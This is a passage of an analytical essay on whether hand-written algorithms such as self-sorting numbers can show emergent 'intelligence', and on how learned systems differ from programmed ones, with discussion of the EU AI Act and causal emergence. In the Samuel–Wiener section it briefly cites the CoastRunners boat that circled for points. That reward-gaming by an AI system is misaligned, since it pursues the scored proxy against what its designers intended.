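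They also measured how often a number's neighbour followed the same rule. With two rules, this share starts at 0.5 because the rules are assigned at random, and returns to 0.5 once the list is sorted because a number's final place doesn't depend on its rule. The share rose in between, although no rule checks which rule a neighbour follows. Their methods section defines the measure more strictly, as the share of numbers whose neighbours all match, but with two rules that would start near 0.25, and their results start at 0.5.

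As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with two labels for a single rule, so that the "types" differed only in name.

| Rules mixed | Peak | Peak in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 |

The paper lists the controls in a different order from the mixtures, so it is easy to match these figures wrongly. It also names each control after a pair of rules without explaining which single rule the numbers followed. A mixture of all three rules peaked at 0.62, but the paper reports no control for it.

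In two of the three pairs, more than half of the rise above 0.5 also appears in the control, where there is nothing to group. Some rise is expected there because a peak is the highest point of a fluctuating series. In a random list of 100 numbers, the share of matching neighbours has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so its maximum over a long run will usually be well above 0.5. According to a figure caption in the paper, the controls stay near 0.5 and the mixtures peak at about 0.6. The plotted lines may average all the runs at each moment, which would flatten the peaks, but the paper does not explain the difference.

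The fair comparison is therefore with the control, not with 0.5. Over 100 runs, even the 0.04 gap in grouping is too large to be chance, but it is only about as big as the ordinary variation between control runs.

### Rules that work at different speeds

Zhang and colleagues' first hypothesis was that the rules work at different speeds. In an invented example, the odd numbers in a list follow a fast rule and the even numbers follow a slow one. The small odd numbers reach the left end first, so 1 and 3 are next to each other until 2 arrives between them. Fast and slow numbers alternate in the sorted list, but halfway through sorting, a group of fast numbers is at the front. This grouping doesn't require numbers to detect each other's rules.

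They tested the idea with lists containing ten copies each of the values 1 to 10. Copies of the same value can stand in any order, so the final sorting no longer has to break up the groups. Grouping lasted to the end in the two mixtures that included selection, at 0.65 with bubble and 0.70 with insertion. In the mixture of bubble and insertion, it peaked at 0.63 only 13 percent of the way through. This fits the speed explanation well, since selection needs less than half as many swaps as the other two rules, and those two need about the same number. The paper accepts that speed can explain the grouping. (It also reports that both final values exceeded the peaks in the original experiment, but 0.65 is lower than 0.72.)

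The total number of swaps cannot explain the small effect in the mixture of bubble and insertion rules, but the timing of swaps might. A number with the insertion rule has to wait until everything on its left is in order, so early in a run the bubble numbers start nearly all the swaps on the right-hand side. A direct test would be to give every number the same rule but let half of them act only on every second turn. If the numbers then grouped by speed, that would show that a difference in speed is enough to cause grouping. Zhang and colleagues varied the rules and the values, but did not vary speed within a single rule.

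They also made half of the numbers sort upwards and half downwards. The lists settled in a partly sorted state, in which bubble sort had the most influence, followed by selection sort and then insertion sort. Insertion sort probably had the least because its numbers move only once those to their left are in order, and the opposing numbers keep disturbing that order.

### The claim of minimal intelligence

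Following James, the paper uses "intelligence" to mean some degree of competence at reaching a goal despite obstacles, and by that definition it credits the sorting rules with a minimal form of intelligence. "There is no magic here, of course", Zhang and colleagues write, since everything follows from the rules, but they stress that no one had predicted the grouping from them.

Some of their language goes further than the results. They describe the grouping as a behaviour that can "aim for" a particular value, such as 0.69, but levelling off at a value is not evidence of aiming for it. To test for aiming, they would need to push the grouping away from that value and see whether it returned.

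In *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, an episode of the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, Levin asks whether numbers might group because a neighbour with the same rule is more predictable. Friston, a neuroscientist who developed a theory of living things as systems that minimise surprise, says one can describe the grouping in those terms. He adds that his principle applies to anything that organises itself, and that the work resembles artificial-life games from the 1990s. But if the principle fits every such system, its fit here is not evidence that sorting is special. The speed explanation more specifically predicts that grouping should last when selection is in the mixture, as it did in the experiment with repeated values.

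The podcaster Brett Hall (2026) makes a different criticism in *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*, an episode of his show ToKCast subtitled "Bait and Switch". He disputes the claim that well-known algorithms show unusual behaviour that nobody had bothered to look for. A listener, vladiim, gives the argument in more detail in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* According to vladiim, once each number acts independently, the researchers are studying a system of many interacting agents rather than the original algorithm, and the Game of Life had shown by 1970 that simple local rules produce complex patterns.

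This is a good objection to the grouping result, which cannot arise in an ordinary sorting program because it applies one set of instructions to all its numbers. The objection has less force against the backtracking, which appeared in the ordinary programs too. It does not affect whether learning is necessary for unspecified behaviour, because although the rewritten system may be new, people wrote all its rules and none of them changes.

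Before Hall's episode, Levin had already answered a broader version of the charge in a November 2025 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*. He rejects any sharp line between things with minds and things without, and argues that talk of "category errors" stops scientists from trying the tools of behavioural science on simple systems. The interview does not settle whether the rewriting changed the subject.

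*Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) proposes to resolve such disputes by measuring intelligence as search efficiency. A number would be better than an argument over words, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. There are about $9 \times 10^{157}$ ways to arrange 100 numbers, and insertion sort finds the right one in about 2,475 swaps. Every textbook sorting program is vastly more efficient than blind guessing, so people who doubt that sorting programs are intelligent would probably reject that baseline rather than change their minds.

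### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

People were arguing about whether machines can do anything new long before these experiments. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed, had no pretensions to originate anything and could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought the view that machines cannot surprise us rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Fung's program illustrates the mistake, because readers can see all four lines and many still get the result wrong.

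Turing expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the source is a machine, a book or a person. His answer counts against using surprise to show that machines can't originate anything, but surprise still depends on the observer as much as it does in the 1999 emergence test.

Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play draughts well enough to beat him. In *Science* in 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, cited it as an example of machines that go beyond some of their designers' limitations. He warned that people should be sure they give a machine the purpose they want, because a fast machine might act on a bad purpose before they could intervene. Samuel replied in the same journal that year that a machine has no will of its own. He argued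 that its apparent intentions were either the programmer's or followed from them by rules the programmer had specified, and that, apart from malfunctions, nothing came out that had not been put in.

Samuel and Wiener disagree less than they seem to, because "put in" can mean two things. If it means that the output follows from the program and its inputs, Samuel is right about both the glider and the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners, but he is wrong if it means that somebody had the output in mind. His argument is a good reason not to think the boat was rebelling. It doesn't answer Wiener's warning, because a consequence that follows strictly from the rules can still be one that nobody wants.

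### Four places to draw a line

Surprising behaviour does not distinguish learning systems from static algorithms. Fung's sorting program and the gliders in the Game of Life surprised the people who wrote the rules. Engineers who reward a robot for forward speed, however, are not surprised when it learns to walk.

Dependence on data is not enough either, since the output of any sorting program depends on the list it receives. K-means is also a fixed procedure whose output depends on the data. A stricter test would be whether the data determine the rule that the system applies to *later* inputs. A sorting program fails this test because it sorts the thousandth list by the same rule as the first. K-means also fails if researchers only group one set of patients, but it passes if they use the resulting group centres to classify new patients, as some of the diabetes studies did, because the data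 have then produced a new rule.

Learning, in the sense of changing with experience, describes training better than it describes the trained system. Developers often freeze a network's weights before they use it, which makes it a fixed program that performs the same arithmetic on every input. The frozen pricing programs could no longer learn, but they still charged high prices. The Sokoban network had a memory that changed during a level, but its weights stayed the same. Plenty of ordinary software also changes with use, such as a text editor that keeps a list of recently opened files, but that isn't learning in the sense that matters here.

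The best of the four candidates is that people did not write the rules. It puts frozen networks on one side, and Fung's program, the Game of Life and the self-moving numbers on the other. But people write the training procedure, so at that level a learning system is as hand-written as any other. Automated search is also common outside machine learning. Wolfram's *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century* describes engineering in the Game of Life as a mixture of human effort and fairly automated exploration, in pursuit of objectives that people had already thought of. When a computer finds a pattern this way, no person designed the pattern, though people wrote the rules it runs on.

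The distinction between learned and hand-written rules also concerns a system's history rather than its behaviour. Someone could copy the 225 prices that a Q-learning seller prefers into a program by hand. The program would charge the same prices as the frozen original in every situation, so nobody could determine from their behaviour which one had learned them. The origin of a rule still matters to the people responsible for the system. A programmer usually had a reason for each line of code and can be asked about it, whereas the developers of a trained network have to discover its rules by experiment.

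### The legal definition of an AI system

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses inference to distinguish AI systems from other software. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act's introductory text adds that the definition should not cover systems based on rules that people alone have defined to carry out operations automatically. An AI system "may" adapt after release but does not have to, so freezing a network's weights does not exclude it from the definition.

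In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the definition. Under them, inference can happen while developers build a system, when a model is derived from data, and not only when the system runs. The Commission lists clustering as an unsupervised learning technique and gives the example of grouping chemical compounds to look for new drugs. K-means can therefore qualify even though people wrote every step of the procedure, because they did not specify the groups. A particular use would still have to meet the rest of the definition.

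The guidelines exclude basic data processing, including databases that sort or filter records by set criteria. They also exclude a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula, without learning from data.

However, the guidelines include expert systems, even though human experts supply the facts and rules from which these systems draw conclusions. They also exclude some systems that do infer, because these have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. This capacity is a matter of degree, and the guidelines set no numerical threshold. They are also not binding, so the courts may draw the line elsewhere. The guidelines still give sensible results for most of the cases considered here, and these results do not depend on whether a system's behaviour is surprising. The self-moving numbers would probably be excluded despite their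 unexpected grouping, while a trained network that behaves exactly as expected would be included.

### Causal emergence

A distinction based on what happens inside a system would not require knowing its history. Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, studied one candidate basis, causal emergence, in RL agents. Causal emergence measures how much information about a system's future is available from the whole system but not from any part alone.

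For example, a machine might have two switches, A and B. At each step, A turns on if exactly one of the two switches was on before, and otherwise turns off. A coin toss sets B. Someone who knows the current position of both switches can predict A's next position with certainty, but someone who knows only one can do no better than guess. The pair therefore carries information about A's future that neither switch carries alone. Pigozzi and Levin add up two amounts of this kind, the information the whole carries about the future of its parts and the information it carries about its own future.

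The experiment trained agents on six tasks, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Each task had ten runs for every combination of two training algorithms and two kinds of network, one with memory and one without. At 21 points in each run, the weights were frozen while the agent played ten episodes, and 64 numbers from inside its network were recorded at every step.

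An exact calculation for 64 numbers would be far too slow, so they split the numbers into two groups, averaged each group and compared the two averages with the whole. They also assumed bell-shaped distributions. Under that assumption, the information that one quantity carries about another depends only on their correlation $\rho$:

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2} \ln(1 - \rho^2).$$

This makes the calculation practical, but it can miss all-or-nothing relationships. In the machine with two switches, every correlation is zero, so the formula would give a value of zero for the information.

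Causal emergence early in training predicted an agent's final reward better than a set of standard measures of the network's activity, such as entropy. In most tasks, its changes over training also corresponded to long-term improvement in reward, but not to short-term changes. Causal emergence was distinct from the standard measures. For any task and measure, at most 6 percent of runs showed a significant correlation with it, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance.

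These are correlations. Pigozzi and Levin hope that researchers will be able to adjust causal emergence to produce better agents, but to show that it contributes to reward, they would have to change it and see whether the reward also changed.

Even if causal emergence were causally linked to reward, it would not be a test for learning. The researchers froze the policies whenever they measured them, so every score in the study belongs to a fixed program. The machine with two switches has causal emergence by definition, and a person wrote its rules in two sentences. The measure might still distinguish agents that are learning well from agents that are learning badly, which would be useful.

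The study compared trained agents only with one another and included no hand-written controllers. The pendulum task would be a good place to add one, since engineers have been able to balance a pendulum with a few lines of code for decades. If a hand-written controller with several internal variables matched a trained network in both reward and causal emergence, the measure would be tracking competence or the demands of the task. If trained networks consistently had higher causal emergence at equal reward, that would be some reason to think that learning changes a program in a way its behaviour does not reveal.
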